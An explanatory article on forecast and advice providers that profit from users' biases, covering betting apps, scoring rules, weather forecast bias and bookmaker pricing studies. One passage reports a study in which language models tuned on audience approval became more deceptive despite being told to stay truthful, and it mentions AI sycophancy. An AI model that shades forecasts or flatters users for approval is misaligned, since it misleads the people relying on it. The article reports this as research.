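# When the provider of a forecasting or advice model profits from its users' biases

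## What does it mean to shade a forecast or a piece of advice?

To shade a forecast, a price or a piece of advice is to move it away from the provider's best estimate in a direction that pays the provider. The provider is whoever earns money by supplying it. Companies that sell forecasts or advice do not always gain when their customers learn the truth. A bookmaker earns more from a bettor who overrates her team, and a stockbroker who charges by the trade earns more from a client who overrates his own judgement. Economists have studied this conflict of interest for decades in betting, racing and finance. It now also arises with AI models that answer questions about the future for people about to spend money based on the answers.

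A user bias is a systematic error in what users believe or choose. For example, a football fan who asks a prediction app whether her team will win may already be too optimistic. Love, Kopeć and Guest (2015), in *Optimism Bias in Fans and Sports Reporters*, asked 1,116 fans of the National Football League (NFL) how many of the season's 16 games their favourite team would win. Every win is another team's loss, so the average over all teams has to be 8. The fans predicted an average of 9.59 wins for their favourite team and 6.10 for the team they most disliked. People who liked the Cincinnati Bengals predicted 6.6 more wins for the team, on average, than people who disliked it.

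Suppose the company behind the app estimates the Bengals' chance of winning at 0.6, and a bookmaker charges $65 for a bet that returns $100 if they win. At 0.6, the bet is worth $60, so the user should not buy it. If the app displays 0.8, the bet looks worth $80, so she buys it and loses $5 on average. Whether the company gains from this depends on how it makes its money.

Products close to this one exist. Better Collective, a sports-betting media company, runs an AI bet-building app named Playbook, which links to bookmakers and prediction markets. In one version, according to a company release, a fan sends Playbook a bet idea or a screenshot, receives a filled-in betting slip and places the bet in two clicks. Parlays, which are single bets on several outcomes that pay only if all of them happen, make up more than 90% of activity, according to a summary of the company's announcement of the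 app's American launch. The owner of such a product has a reason to care what the fan believes, but that doesn't show that the product misleads her.

### Five ways to earn money from a forecast

With a **subscription**, the provider earns for as long as the user keeps paying, so it gains when users overrate the service or forget to cancel. Einav, Klopack and Mahoney (2025), in *Selling Subscriptions*, studied the months in which a bank replaced a customer's payment card, when a subscription lapses unless the customer actively renews it. They found that cancellations jumped in those months, and they estimate that inertia roughly doubles sellers' revenue on average. A forecast provider that sells subscriptions has a stake in whether it puts the Bengals' chance at 0.6 or 0.8 only if flattering numbers keep the supporter subscribed.

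A provider funded by advertising earns more when its forecasts attract more attention. It can therefore profit from users' preference for pleasant, dramatic or alarming forecasts over dull ones, even if the resulting errors cost users no money.

A **commission** rewards the provider for sending a customer to another business. If the bookmaker pays a flat sum for each new account, the app's owner profits from any exaggeration that gets the supporter to sign up, and has no stake in how she does afterwards. A revenue share is worse for her, because it pays the referrer a percentage of what referred customers lose. At 30%, for example, the owner would collect $1.50 of her $5 loss.

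A fee per trade makes users' overconfidence profitable for the provider, since a fan who overrates a team's chances and a rival who underrates them both trade and pay the fee. Barber and Odean (2000), in *Trading Is Hazardous to Your Wealth*, followed 66,465 households with accounts at a large discount broker from 1991 to 1996. The households that traded most earned 11.4% a year while the market returned 17.9%, and Barber and Odean argue that overconfidence can explain both the trading and the poor results. Even a fee that looks small next to the sum at stake reduces the user's expected return. In a worked example from How Gambling Works' *Kalshi's Favorite Lie*, a user of Kalshi, an American prediction market, bets on a fair coin flip and after the fee risks $51.75 to win $48.25, an expected loss of about 3.4%.

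Finally, the provider can **take the other side of the bet**, as a bookmaker does. Then the supporter's whole $5 goes to the provider. The two user biases that matter most here are sentiment bias and the favourite-longshot bias. *Home advantage and mispricing in indoor sports' ghost games* describes sentiment bias as betting for reasons, such as a team's popularity, that have no bearing on its chance of winning. The favourite-longshot bias is the pattern that bets on unlikely winners lose more per unit staked than bets on likely ones. Good advice to the user can directly cost this provider money, yet bookmakers have started to offer research help. *FanDuel Adds Rewards Club, AI Tools Ahead of NFL Season* (2026) describes AI research tools that the bookmaker FanDuel was adding to its betting app.

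Real companies combine these ways of making money. Better Collective says that Playbook earns money when a user places a bet, which adds to the company's existing income from customer referral and brand advertising. The company also sells a subscription to prediction-market traders, according to *Better Collective Launches Prediction Pro Ahead Of US Midterms* (2026). An outsider who knows only that a firm "sells predictions" can therefore infer little about which mistakes it profits from.

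### Prices and forecasts

Shading a price doesn't necessarily deceive anyone, because a price is an offer to trade. A bookmaker who charges the supporter $65 for a bet worth $60 is offering poor terms, which she may refuse, but is making no claim about the Bengals. Shading a forecast is deceptive because a forecast is a statement of belief. If the app's owner believes the probability is 0.6 but displays 0.8, the owner has told her something false, even if she never bets.

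It is harder to say what counts as shading in a prediction market, because prices there look like probabilities. If a contract costs 8 cents and pays $1 if an event happens, a buyer may read the price as an 8% chance. *Makers and Takers* (Bürgi, Deng and Whelan, 2026) examined more than 300,000 Kalshi contracts and found that prices were informative, increasingly so as a market neared its close. Yet contracts under 10 cents won far less often than their buyers needed to break even. This could happen without anyone misstating a belief, since the paper describes traders as only posting offers ("makers") or accepting them ("takers").

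Fees can also make a price differ from the true probability. In *How Do Prediction Market Fees Affect Prices and Participants?*, Whelan starts with a model in which the two are equal when there are no fees. A fee on winnings generally makes them differ, but a trading fee that falls equally on both sides of a contract does not. A provider that copies a market price into a chat window and labels it "the chance" is presenting an offer to trade as its own forecast, including the market's errors.

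### Scoring a forecast

Calibration is how closely stated probabilities match how often the events happen. Teams that the app gives a 0.8 chance of winning should win about 80 times in 100.

Calibration alone is a weak guarantee. Bickel and Kim (2008), in *Verification of The Weather Channel Probability of Precipitation Forecasts*, note that a forecaster who always gives the long-run average will be well calibrated, though such forecasts don't distinguish wet days from dry ones. Errors can also cancel. Suppose the app gives the user's own team a 0.6 chance of winning in each of ten games where its true chance is 0.5, and gives a team she dislikes the same 0.6 in each of ten games where its true chance is 0.7. The two teams win about twelve of the twenty games, so the record looks perfect, although every forecast was shaded towards the result she wanted.

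The Brier score, which dates from 1950, catches this. It is the squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, counting 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not, so lower is better. (Brier's original version adds up the gaps for both outcomes, as *Ranking earthquake forecasts using proper scoring rules* (2021) sets out, and so comes to exactly twice the figures below.) If the true chance is *q* and the forecaster reports *p*, the expected score is

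q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = q(1 − q) + (p − q)².

The first term on the right is the luck of the game, which no forecaster can remove. The second is the square of the shading. For the Bengals, with a true chance of 0.6:

| Displayed probability | Score if they win | Score if they lose | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.16 | 0.36 | 0.24 |
| 0.8 | 0.04 | 0.64 | 0.28 |

The difference is 0.04, which is 0.2 squared. Any other departure from 0.6 also raises the expected score, so the Brier score is a proper scoring rule. *Theory and Applications of Proper Scoring Rules* (2014) defines this as a rule under which a forecaster minimises her expected penalty by reporting what she believes. *Foresight Arena* (2026), a benchmark for AI forecasting agents, uses the Brier score for this reason and contrasts it with trading profit, which an agent can raise by betting heavily on near-certainties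 without predicting any better.

The rule rewards honesty only in a forecaster whose income or standing depends on the score. The owner of the betting app loses nothing from the 0.04 and may well collect the $1.50.

The other limit is that the damage is hard for a user to see. In the table, the shaded forecast scores better when the Bengals win, which they do six times in ten, so a user who checks the app game by game will usually find that the shaded forecast did well. Even a user who could compare it with the honest 0.6 forecast would need roughly a hundred such games before the average difference in score reached two standard errors, and one team needs more than five regular seasons to play that many.

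### Deliberate shading, emergent shading and honest error

Rain forecasts show how hard it is to tell why a probability is off. Bickel and Kim checked The Weather Channel's forecasts for 42 American locations over 14 months in 2004–2006. When the same-day forecast gave a 20% chance of rain, rain fell 5.5% of the time. Same-day forecasts between 40% and 90% roughly matched how often it rained.

The best-known explanation is that the company did it on purpose. Curry (2012), in *The weatherman is not a moron*, quotes an article in which the forecaster Nate Silver argued that viewers forgive a sunny day after a rain warning but blame the weatherman when unexpected rain ruins a picnic. Bruce Rose, a former vice president of the channel, told Silver that with "zero bias in precipitation, we'd probably be in trouble." In a passage from his 2012 book, transcribed by a reader in a comment on Econlib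 (2014), Silver calls the bias deliberate and attributes it to economic incentives. If so, this was deliberate shading, in which someone knows the more accurate number but publishes a different one.

Bickel and Kim, who worked closely with the same Bruce Rose, suspected a more mundane cause, the channel's software for editing forecasts. Meteorologists edited the description of a forecast, say from "partly cloudy" to "isolated thunder", rather than its probabilities. The software then made the smallest change to the underlying numbers that would fit the new words. Any probability up to 29% counted as a dry forecast, and the software seemed to treat all dry forecasts as much the same. Both accounts could be right, since a company has little reason to quickly fix a fault that its viewers never complain about.

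Curry partly defends rain forecasts that lean towards caution, on the grounds that getting caught without an umbrella is worse than carrying one for nothing. This is a good argument for cautious advice, but a poor one for changing the forecast. "Take an umbrella" can be sound advice at a 5% chance of rain, but displaying that chance as 20% is still wrong, and it misleads roofers and wedding planners, who face different consequences. A provider shades its advice when, to make more money, it recommends something other than what it thinks best for the user.

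Shading can also emerge without anyone choosing it. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) had two small language models write sales pitches, campaign statements and social media posts, and let simulated customers, voters and readers pick the versions they preferred. After they trained each model on the preferred versions, nine of ten measures of bad behaviour rose, even though the models were instructed to stay truthful. The size of the changes varied. One model's rate of disinformation in social media posts rose from 1.66% to 4.79%, while the other model's fell. The headline 14% rise in deceptive marketing was an increase from 2.28% of pitches to 2.60%. The simulated audiences were also language models, although in a check on the sales task, people preferred the trained model's text in 520 of 925 comparisons. The experiment shows that selecting for approval can produce false claims that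 nobody requested. Sycophancy, an AI model's tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy, is the best-known behaviour that may arise this way in products people use.

Emergent shading does not quite fit the definition. When shading is deliberate, someone has an estimate of 0.6 to compare with the 0.8 on the screen. A model tuned on revenue may contain no such second number, so its output has to be compared with what the system would have produced without the tuning.

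Plain error can also bias a forecast. Love and colleagues examined forecasts from the sports network ESPN, which had assigned one expert to each of the 32 NFL teams to predict that team's 2014 record. The experts predicted an average of 8.93 wins, although the average across all teams had to be 8. They may have studied their own team's improvements and missed everybody else's. A reader may be unable to tell an honest optimist from a provider who shades, because both can publish the same numbers.

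### What it takes to show the problem

A convincing case that a provider in any market shades its forecasts or advice therefore needs evidence of an incentive to mislead, output biased in the direction that profits the provider, and a causal link between the incentive and the bias. Contracts and accounts can usually establish the incentive. Establishing the bias requires data on outcomes and care in counting them. *The Favorite-Longshot Bias in Prediction Markets* (2026), a study of the market Polymarket, finds that purchases of long shots lose money when each market counts equally or when all the dollars are pooled, but show a gain when related contracts are grouped into events and each event counts equally.

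The causal link is the hardest to establish, and researchers usually look for it by comparing providers with different incentives. Bickel, Floehr and Kim (2011) did this for rain in *Comparing NWS PoP Forecasts to Third-Party Providers*, using almost 13 million forecasts from 2008 to 2010. The Weather Channel's next-day probabilities were too high by 3.2 percentage points in the cool half of the year and 0.6 in the warm half. Those of the National Weather Service, a public agency without advertisers, were too low by 1.7 and 3.0 points, partly because Bickel and colleagues counted a missing figure as zero. A general policy of sparing viewers a surprise soaking could explain The Weather Channel's next-day results, but not its three-day forecasts, which were for the same audience and were too low by 2.0 and 2.6 points.

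## Do bookmakers set prices against what bettors believe?

Betting allows a cleaner test than rain forecasts do. The bookmaker publishes a price, the game's result settles every bet, and for some bookmakers researchers can also see how customers split their money between the two teams. Researchers can then test whether a bookmaker only charges a commission or also sets prices that exploit its customers' mistakes.

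Most of the research concerns point spreads. If the Bengals are 3.5-point favourites, a bet on them pays only if they win by 4 or more, and a bet on their opponents pays otherwise. A team "covers" when bets on it pay. Both sides usually pay the same. A bettor normally risks $110 to win $100, and the bookmaker's commission, the vig, comes from the losers. Raising the spread makes the Bengals less likely to cover, so a bookmaker can worsen the terms for their fans without changing the payout.

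### The balanced book and two alternatives

In the most familiar account, the bookmaker tries to set a spread that attracts equal money to both sides. For each pair of opposing $110 bets, the bookmaker uses the loser's $110 to pay the winner's $100 profit and keeps $10, whichever team wins. The bookmaker can do this by predicting how people will bet, without having an opinion about the football. Whelan, in *The Balanced Book Myth*, finds versions of this account in Google's AI summary, in the top answer on Reddit and on Wikipedia. Humphreys (2010), in *Prices, Point Spreads and Profits*, says nearly every economist who wrote about point spreads over some thirty years also relied on it.

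In *How Do Markets Function?*, a working paper that led to a 2004 article in *The Economic Journal*, the economist Steven Levitt (2002) points out that a bookmaker that forecasts games at least as well as its customers can set an accurate spread, one that each team has an even chance of covering. Most of the money may go to one side, and the bookmaker will lose heavily on some games, but over many games it earns the vig. A bookmaker that also knows which side its customers prefer can earn more by shading the spread slightly against that side.

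These policies are easy to confuse. Suppose bettors overrate favourites. To balance the money, the bookmaker has to make favourites a bad enough bet that half the money moves to the underdogs. Favourites will then cover less than half the time, even though the bookmaker only followed its customers. Lopsided betting doesn't prove shading either, because a bookmaker that sets accurate prices will see it too if its customers are biased. Only shading predicts both lopsided betting and favourites that cover less than half the time.

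| If bettors overrate favourites and the bookmaker ... | Money on favourites | How often favourites cover |
|---|---|---|
| balances the money | half | less than half the time |
| prices accurately | more than half | half the time |
| shades | more than half | less than half the time |

### Levitt's profit formula

Let *p* be the probability that the favourite covers and *f* the fraction of the money bet on the favourite. Let *v* be the vig as a fraction of what a winning bet earns, usually 0.1. For each unit bet, the bookmaker collects 1 + *v* if the bet loses and pays out 1 if it wins.

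The favourite fails to cover with probability 1 − *p*, in which case the losing side holds *f* of the money. It covers with probability *p*, and then the losing side holds 1 − *f*. The expected share of the money on the losing side is therefore

L = (1 − p)f + p(1 − f) = f + p − 2pf.

The rest, 1 − L, is on the winning side, so the expected profit per unit bet is

(1 + v)L − (1 − L) = (2 + v)(f + p − 2pf) − 1.

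With an accurate spread, *p* is 0.5 and L is 0.5 however the money splits. The profit is then *v*/2, or 5.0%. A balanced book, with *f* at 0.5, also earns 5.0%, whatever the value of *p*. Rearranging the formula shows what it takes to earn more:

v/2 + 2(2 + v)(½ − p)(f − ½).

The extra profit is the shading multiplied by the bettors' lean towards the favourite, so neither is worth anything without the other. Suppose 63% of the money backs a side that covers 48% of the time. L is 0.63 + 0.48 − 0.6048 = 0.5052, and the profit is 2.1 × 0.5052 − 1, or about 6.1%. Two points of shading have raised the bookmaker's profit by more than a fifth. (Levitt measures profit against the $100 a bettor hopes to win. As a share of the $110 she stakes, which is how the industry measures its hold, the two figures are 4.5% and 5.5%.)

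Shading has a cost, because each time the bookmaker worsens the terms, some bettors switch to the other side, where it now offers better than fair odds. If it keeps shading until the money splits evenly, its profit falls back to 5.0%. If the lean shrinks in proportion to the shading, profit peaks when half of the original lean is left.

### How skilled bettors limit the distortion

A bettor who risks $110 to win $100 breaks even by winning 11 bets out of 21, or 52.4%. If a bookmaker shades the spread so far against favourites that they cover less than 47.6% of the time, anyone can make money by betting on every underdog, without knowing anything about football. Levitt argues that the amount bet this way could be enormous, since the winners would have more to bet each year and their success would attract investors.

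This cap tightly limits what a bookmaker can earn. A bookmaker that earns 5% with accurate prices would earn 6.3% at the cap if 63% of the money it took was on favourites, and 10% if every customer backed the favourite.

In practice, bettors with some skill leave a bookmaker less room to shade its prices. Someone whose picks would win 51% of the time at accurate prices loses money because of the vig. If she mostly picks underdogs and the bookmaker's shading raises their chances by two percentage points, she wins 53% of the time and makes a profit. A bookmaker that shades must therefore either have few such customers or restrict how much they can bet.

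Levitt found little sign of skilled bettors in his data. Contestants who had done well up to a given week did no better than others afterwards, and the spread of final results looked much like the outcome of coin tosses. He had to assume that contestants who dropped out would have won half their remaining picks, which biases the coin-toss comparison towards finding no skill.

### A season of football picks

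Levitt's data came from a contest that an online bookmaker ran during the 2001–02 NFL season. The 285 contestants each paid $250 to enter and picked five games a week against the spread for 17 weeks. The contestant with the most correct picks won 60% of the $71,250 in entry fees. After dropouts and missed weeks, the data included 19,770 picks on 242 games.

In the median game, almost two-thirds of the picks were on one team. If contestants had picked at random, the more popular team would have drawn between 50% and 55% of the picks in nearly two-thirds of games, but only a fifth of games were that even. The imbalance was also predictable. Visiting favourites drew more than half of the picks in over 90% of their games, so a bookmaker who wanted to balance the money would have raised the spread against them.

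Levitt also examined how often each type of team covered the spread in 4,793 games from 1980 to 2001. The two underdog figures in the last column are 100% minus his figures for favourites.

| Type of bet | Share of picks in such games | Picks that won, 2001–02 | Teams that covered, 1980–2001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Home favourite | 56.1% | 49.1% | 48.8% |
| Visiting underdog | 43.9% | 50.4% | 51.2% |
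| Visiting favourite | 68.2% | 47.8% | 46.7% |
| Home underdog | 31.8% | 57.7% | 53.3% |

The more popular a type of bet was, the less often it won. Across all types, 60.6% of picks were on favourites, but favourites covered the spread only 48.2% of the time over the 21 seasons. Shading predicts this combination. Betting against every visiting favourite would have made a small profit, although the 53.3% success rate in 1,483 games is less than one standard error above the 52.4% needed to break even.

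From the mix of picks and the win rate of each type, Levitt calculated that bettors should win 49.45% of their bets. The bookmaker's gross profit would then be 6.16% rather than 5.0%, an increase of 23%. He judged the added risk small. In his example, a bookmaker with 63% of the money on one side of every game would lose money less than once in a hundred seasons.

The 23% is an estimate of what the bookmaker could expect, not what happened in the contest. Contestants won 50.1% of their picks, which at the usual vig would have given the bookmaker about 4.8%, slightly less than a balanced book would. They seem to have favoured the right teams a little more often than the formula assumes, though Levitt could not distinguish this from luck. Bettors making mock bets on another website that season won 49.5%, close to Levitt's prediction.

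The larger weakness is that these were contest entries. Contestants did not win or lose money on individual games, every pick counted equally, and Levitt could not see whether a few bettors with large bankrolls were taking the other side in ordinary bets with the bookmaker. Only 100 of the 285 contestants submitted picks in all 17 weeks. The contest also fixed its spreads on Tuesday but accepted entries until Friday. Paying most of the prize money to the winner rewards unusual picks, so the entries may have been more evenly split than real bets, which probably worked against Levitt's conclusion.

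### Tests with real bets

The economists Rodney Paul and Andrew Weinbach used bookmakers' own figures instead of contest entries. *Price Setting in the NBA Gambling Market* (2008) summarises their earlier study of the dollars bet at Sportsbook.com on every game of the 2006 NFL season. Favourites drew most of the money, especially when playing away, and betting against the favourite whenever it drew at least 70% of the money would have made a profit. In *NFL bettor biases and price setting* (2011), they again found profits from betting against the public on point spreads, but none on totals, which are bets on whether the two teams' combined score will be above or below a set number.

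The 2006 season happened to suit Levitt's idea. In Humphreys's data from four online bookmakers, favourites covered the spread only 42% of the time that year, compared with 55% in 2005. Someone studying only 2005 could have concluded that bookmakers were losing money to people who bet on favourites.

Humphreys simulated the bookmakers' earnings over four seasons, 2005 to 2008. In more than 90% of games, so much of the money was on one team that the bookmaker would not have profited if that team covered. If all bets had been made at the final spread, the bookmakers would have earned 3.7%, 7.7%, 5.0% and 5.5% in the four seasons, against 5% for a balanced book. At the opening spread, the range was 4.2% to 8.4%. The final-spread figures average about 5.5%, but returns on individual games varied so much that this average has a margin of error of roughly two points either way. Four seasons are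 therefore too few to show that the bookmakers earned more by shading the spread than they would have with a balanced book. Humphreys also had to assume that every game attracted the same amount of money and that bets on both sides were the same size. In most of his tests, the point spread was an unbiased predictor of the final margin.

A later study of the 2020 season, *Revisiting the Balanced Book Hypothesis*, used figures for the number of bets and the amount of money bet. Its results resemble the earlier ones. Bettors preferred big favourites and favourites playing away, underdogs covered more often than they would in an efficient market, and the imbalance appeared profitable for the bookmaker. The results on totals were evenly split.

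The results were different in **basketball**. Paul and Weinbach examined 3,625 National Basketball Association (NBA) games from the 2004–05 to 2006–07 seasons. Bettors placed 58% of their bets on favourites, almost as large a share as in football, and the share rose by about 14 percentage points when the favourite was the visitor. Yet underdogs covered the spread only 50.7% of the time. When more than 70% of the bets were on the favourite, bets on the underdog won 52.5% of the time, which Paul and Weinbach could not distinguish from an even chance.

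That overall figure alone would not rule out shading as slight as Levitt found in football, but the results for visiting favourites are stronger evidence against it. Bettors overbacked these teams most, so a bookmaker exploiting the public should have given them the worst prices. Yet they covered the spread 51.4% of the time, compared with 46.7% in Levitt's 21 NFL seasons. Paul and Weinbach suggest that the NBA market had too few casual bettors for shading to be profitable. An accurate line also protects the bookmaker from professionals, and since most customers bet night after night, it will take their money through the vig anyway.

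### Baseball in 2026

In the newest test, *The Profit—Bias Identity in Sports Betting*, Dmochowski (2026) collected hourly figures from the bookmaker DraftKings for 1,139 Major League Baseball games between the end of May and the end of August 2026. He studied the run line, a bet that always gives the underdog a head start of 1.5 runs, with the bookmaker varying the payouts instead of the spread.

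Dmochowski first corrected a flaw in Levitt's formula that the contest had exposed. Levitt treats how bettors split their money as unrelated to who wins, so the formula overstates profit when bettors lean hardest towards favourites in the games where favourites go on to cover. Dmochowski's version divides the bookmaker's margin into three parts: the hold from a balanced book, the product of shading and lean, and a term for whether bettors tend to put their money on winners or losers.

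At first, the last of these seemed to favour the bookmaker. Home teams that failed to cover had attracted 56.4% of the money, while those that covered had attracted 50.6%. The difference vanished when Dmochowski separated home favourites from home underdogs. Bettors like favourites, and home favourites happened to cover less often than their prices implied, so pooling all the games made it look as if bettors were prone to backing teams that failed to cover.

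The public leaned heavily towards the favourite, whose share of the money exceeded its implied chance of covering by 24 to 30 percentage points. Even so, DraftKings appears to have earned little from this lean. Dmochowski estimated its margin at 5.20% of the money staked (95% confidence interval 0.88% to 9.35%), compared with 4.39% for a balanced book. He detected no shading, and calculated that any shading in the direction of the lean could not have exceeded 3.7 points.

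That ceiling is too high to rule out shading. Because the lean was so large, each point of shading would have added 1.35% of the money staked to the bookmaker's margin. Two points, about what Levitt found in football, would have raised the margin to roughly 7.1%, well inside the confidence interval. DraftKings could therefore have been using shading to increase its margin by more than half, and this test would not have detected it.

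The hourly data give clearer evidence on whether bookmakers try to balance their books. The price did not respond in the twelve hours after the home team's share of the money rose, although bettors moved slightly away from the home team when its price worsened. 6abc's *Bettors benefit from 'customer-friendly' NFL season while chaos rules in CFB* describes a football game in which the spread moved in the opposite direction from the one that would even out the money. It grew in the Philadelphia Eagles' favour during the week, which made the Detroit Lions a more attractive bet, even though most of the betting was already on the Lions.

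Bookmakers' bad seasons also suggest that they don't balance their books. In *The NFL is seeing its most ‘chalked’ season in history*, Dyos (2025) reported that favourites had won more often than in any previous regular season, which pleased bettors and dismayed bookmakers. A bookmaker with balanced books would have had no reason to mind. In *The Book Balancing Myth*, Whelan (2026) quotes a bookmaker who said "it just doesn't happen" about balancing both sides.

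### Do bettors or bookmakers bias the odds?

A price can be wrong without the bookmaker having planned it, and the broadest study of American betting finds errors that look like those of bettors. Moskowitz (2021), in *Asset Pricing and Sports Betting*, found that prices moved towards teams with good recent results between the opening of betting and the start of the game. The game results then reversed those movements, which means the closing prices had overrated these teams. The working-paper version covers 117,442 betting contracts in four sports. It reports that always backing favourites, home teams or high totals lost slightly, in line with the bookmaker's commission (the vig), and that the errors were too small for anyone to exploit after costs.

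These results limit how much bookmakers could be shading prices, but they don't rule shading out. A bookmaker constrained by skilled bettors would keep its price distortions smaller than the cost of betting, and Moskowitz finds distortions that small. An average over four sports could also hide a few points of shading in one of them.

*What drives biased odds in sports betting markets* (Goto and Yamada, 2023) attributes more of the bias in odds to bookmakers. In European football, the odds show the favourite-longshot bias and also overrate teams on a winning streak. Both patterns have persisted as competition among bookmakers has increased. Goto and Yamada argue that this is hard to explain by bettors' irrationality alone, but that the patterns would persist if bookmakers skewed their odds to profit from bettors' errors. Their evidence is a model whose predictions fit the odds, which is weaker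 than a direct comparison of a bookmaker's own estimates with its prices.

Another model fits some of the same facts without assuming that the public is biased. In an example from Whelan's *The Economics of How Bookmakers Set Odds*, the Buffalo Bills have a 70% chance of beating the Miami Dolphins. Bettors' estimates average 70% but range from 60% to 80%. The bettor most optimistic about the Bills will accept a return of $1.25 per dollar staked, which has an expected value of 87.5 cents. The bettor most optimistic about the Dolphins, who gives them a 40% chance, will accept a return of $2.50, which has an expected value of only 75 cents. Only optimists bet on a team, and those who bet on long shots accept worse terms, so the bookmaker profits most by offering worse value on long shots. Hegarty and Whelan (2023), in *Disagreement and Market Structure in Betting Markets*, derive this result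 for a monopoly bookmaker.

The bettor loses about as much under either explanation, but different evidence would test each one. If Whelan is right, a survey showing that football fans are accurate on average would not rule out that the bookmaker profits from mistaken beliefs, because its profit comes from the fans who are wrong enough to bet.

Long shots can also be a bad deal where there is no bookmaker. On the exchange Betfair, where customers bet against each other, Whelan found large, systematic losses on long shots in the later stages of matches. Biased odds alone are therefore poor evidence that a company has shaded them.

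### Different prices for different customers

The most direct evidence of shading comes from *Illegal Sports Bookmakers* (Strumpf, 2003), which analysed records from six illegal bookmakers in and around New York. The Brooklyn district attorney's office had seized most of these records in arrests between 1995 and 2000. The largest bookmaker took nearly $200 million in bets a year. Illegal bookmakers took bets by telephone from people they knew, so they could quote each caller a different price, whereas legal bookmakers in Nevada dealt with anonymous customers and had to offer everyone the same price.

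This works only if the customer doesn't shop around and the bookmaker can predict which side the customer will choose, since a worse price on one team means a better price on the other. Strumpf compared the largest bookmaker's baseball prices with those in Las Vegas at the same minute. Most customers got roughly the Las Vegas price, but about a tenth consistently bet at worse prices, and these tended to be people who always bet for, or always against, the same teams. The prices were even worse for those who bet often, perhaps because the bookmaker had learned more about them.

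Fans of the New York Yankees were the clearest case. A quarter of the customers backed the Yankees in at least 90% of their bets on Yankees games. Strumpf estimated that these customers were willing to pay an extra 4.2 cents per dollar bet, almost twice the normal commission on baseball.

Smaller bookmakers used cruder methods. A mid-sized one gave noticeably worse prices to 7 of its 112 customers. A very small one offered everyone the same price but moved the line about one point against New York teams. On a police recording from another bookmaker, a clerk laughs about a customer who keeps backing the New York Knicks without realising that "the boss is charging him four points extra." The clerk also says that a better-informed customer always gets the Las Vegas line.

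Unlike the studies of legal bookmakers, that recording proves that someone knew the ordinary price and deliberately quoted a customer a worse one because of what the customer believed. But Strumpf calculated that individual pricing added only about 0.3 percentage points to the largest bookmaker's revenue per bet, on top of a commission of two to three per cent. The gain was small because few customers were predictable enough to overcharge, and those who were tended to make small bets.

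According to the records, these bookmakers also cared little about balancing their books. When the largest stood to lose $25,000 on a team, it barely changed the price. It never passed its risk on to other bookmakers, and in Strumpf's simulations its weekly result could range from a loss of $750,000 to a gain of $920,000. Its owners had to keep about $750,000 in reserve. Levitt's estimate that the risk is minimal may hold for a bookmaker with steady betting on a full season of games, but these owners faced a substantial risk.

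There is strong evidence that bookmakers do not simply balance their books, and it holds in every sport with good data on how people bet. The evidence that they shade prices against bettors' biases is less consistent. It is strongest for NFL point spreads, where favourites covered about two percentage points less often than they should have from 1980 to 2001 and fell short again in 2020, but results in individual seasons between 2001 and 2020 varied sharply in both directions. In the NBA, bookmakers seem not to have shaded prices against a similar public bias, and there is not yet enough baseball data to distinguish modest shading from none.

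## How else do betting companies earn from bettors' mistakes?

Levitt estimates that shading point spreads raises a bookmaker's gross profit from 5.0% to about 6.2%. Selling parlays can raise profit far more. In New Jersey, bookmakers keep about four times as much of each dollar staked on parlays as on other bets, according to Whelan's *Compounding an Edge?* (2026). Bookmakers can also earn more without shading prices, by encouraging customers who lose and restricting those who win.

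### How the margin compounds in a parlay

In a parlay, the whole return from each winning bet, or leg, becomes the stake on the next. Suppose each leg has an even chance of winning and returns $1.91 per dollar staked, including the stake. A fair return would be $2, so the bookmaker's margin is 4.5%, about the usual commission on a point spread. On average the bettor gets back 95.5 cents per dollar from one leg. From five legs she gets back

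0.955⁵ = 0.794,

or 79.4 cents. Her expected loss has grown from 4.5% to 20.6%. A $10 parlay on these terms pays $254 if every leg wins, which happens once in 32 tries, whereas a fair payout would be $320.

The bookmaker has not worsened the odds on any leg. Someone who placed the five bets one after another, staking everything she had each time, would lose just as much on average. After ten bets, her average loss would be 37%. Because losses compound as bettors stake their money again, bookmakers have a reason to promote micro-bets, which settle almost at once, such as a bet on the next pitch in a baseball game. Bloomberg Government's *NFL, DraftKings, FanDuel Sued Over Addictive Product Designs* describes a lawsuit alleging that DraftKings and FanDuel built features to push users towards micro-bets.

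A parlay also compounds the bettor's mistakes. Suppose she thinks each of her picks has a 55% chance of winning when the true figure is 50%. She expects a single bet to earn her 5 cents per dollar and a five-leg parlay to earn her 28 cents. On average, the single bet actually loses 4.5 cents and the parlay loses 20.6, so the parlay looks much better to her even though it loses more.

Parlays have grown quickly in New Jersey, as Whelan's figures for the state's bookmakers show:

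| | Parlays, 2021 | Parlays, 2025 | Other bets, 2021 | Other bets, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stakes ($ million) | 2,481 | 3,942 | 8,419 | 8,304 |
| Revenue ($ million) | 434 | 755 | 336 | 407 |
| Hold | 17.5% | 19.2% | 4.0% | 4.9% |

In 2025 parlays made up 32% of stakes and 65% of revenue, up from 23% and 56% in 2021. All of the growth in stakes came from parlays. The bookmakers' overall hold rose from 7.1% to 9.5%. A little over half of that increase came from the shift towards parlays, and the rest came from a higher hold on both parlays and other bets.

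These figures do not show that bookmakers charge more per leg in a parlay. A 4.9% margin compounded over five legs, roughly the average length, gives a loss of 22%, slightly more than the actual 19.2%. The comparison is rough because the average length comes from a national bet-tracking app, and large bets may have fewer legs than small ones.

Some combinations are much more expensive. A study of custom bets that customers requested from bookmakers on Twitter found a margin of 43.7%. This may be because the individual legs carry higher margins. Whelan collected odds from 14 American bookmakers on named NFL players scoring a touchdown, a popular bet to include in parlays. Among the 10% of these bets with the shortest odds, winning bets returned an average of $2.01 per dollar staked, but only 45% won, so bettors lost nearly 10% of their stakes. A parlay of five independent legs at that price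 would lose about 40% on average.

Customers also find it harder to check the price of a same-game parlay, which combines several events in one game. If a quarterback throws three touchdowns, his team is more likely to win, so the chance of both happening is higher than the product of the separate chances. Bookmakers typically estimate the combined chance by simulating the game many times, which few customers can do, and quote one price for the whole parlay.

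### Why do people buy long parlays?

Overconfidence is the obvious explanation, and betting sites often recommend parlays as a way for skilled bettors to compound their advantage. Whelan shows that this is poor advice even for someone who really has an advantage. Suppose a bettor has $10,000, each of her picks has an even chance of winning, and bookmakers have misjudged the odds so that she gains 1% per leg on average. The Kelly criterion, a rule that sets stakes to maximise the long-run growth of a bettor's money, then gives these results:

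| Legs | Stake | Expected gain |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $98.04 | $0.98 |
| 2 | $65.25 | $1.31 |
| 3 | $41.84 | $1.27 |
| 5 | $15.63 | $0.80 |

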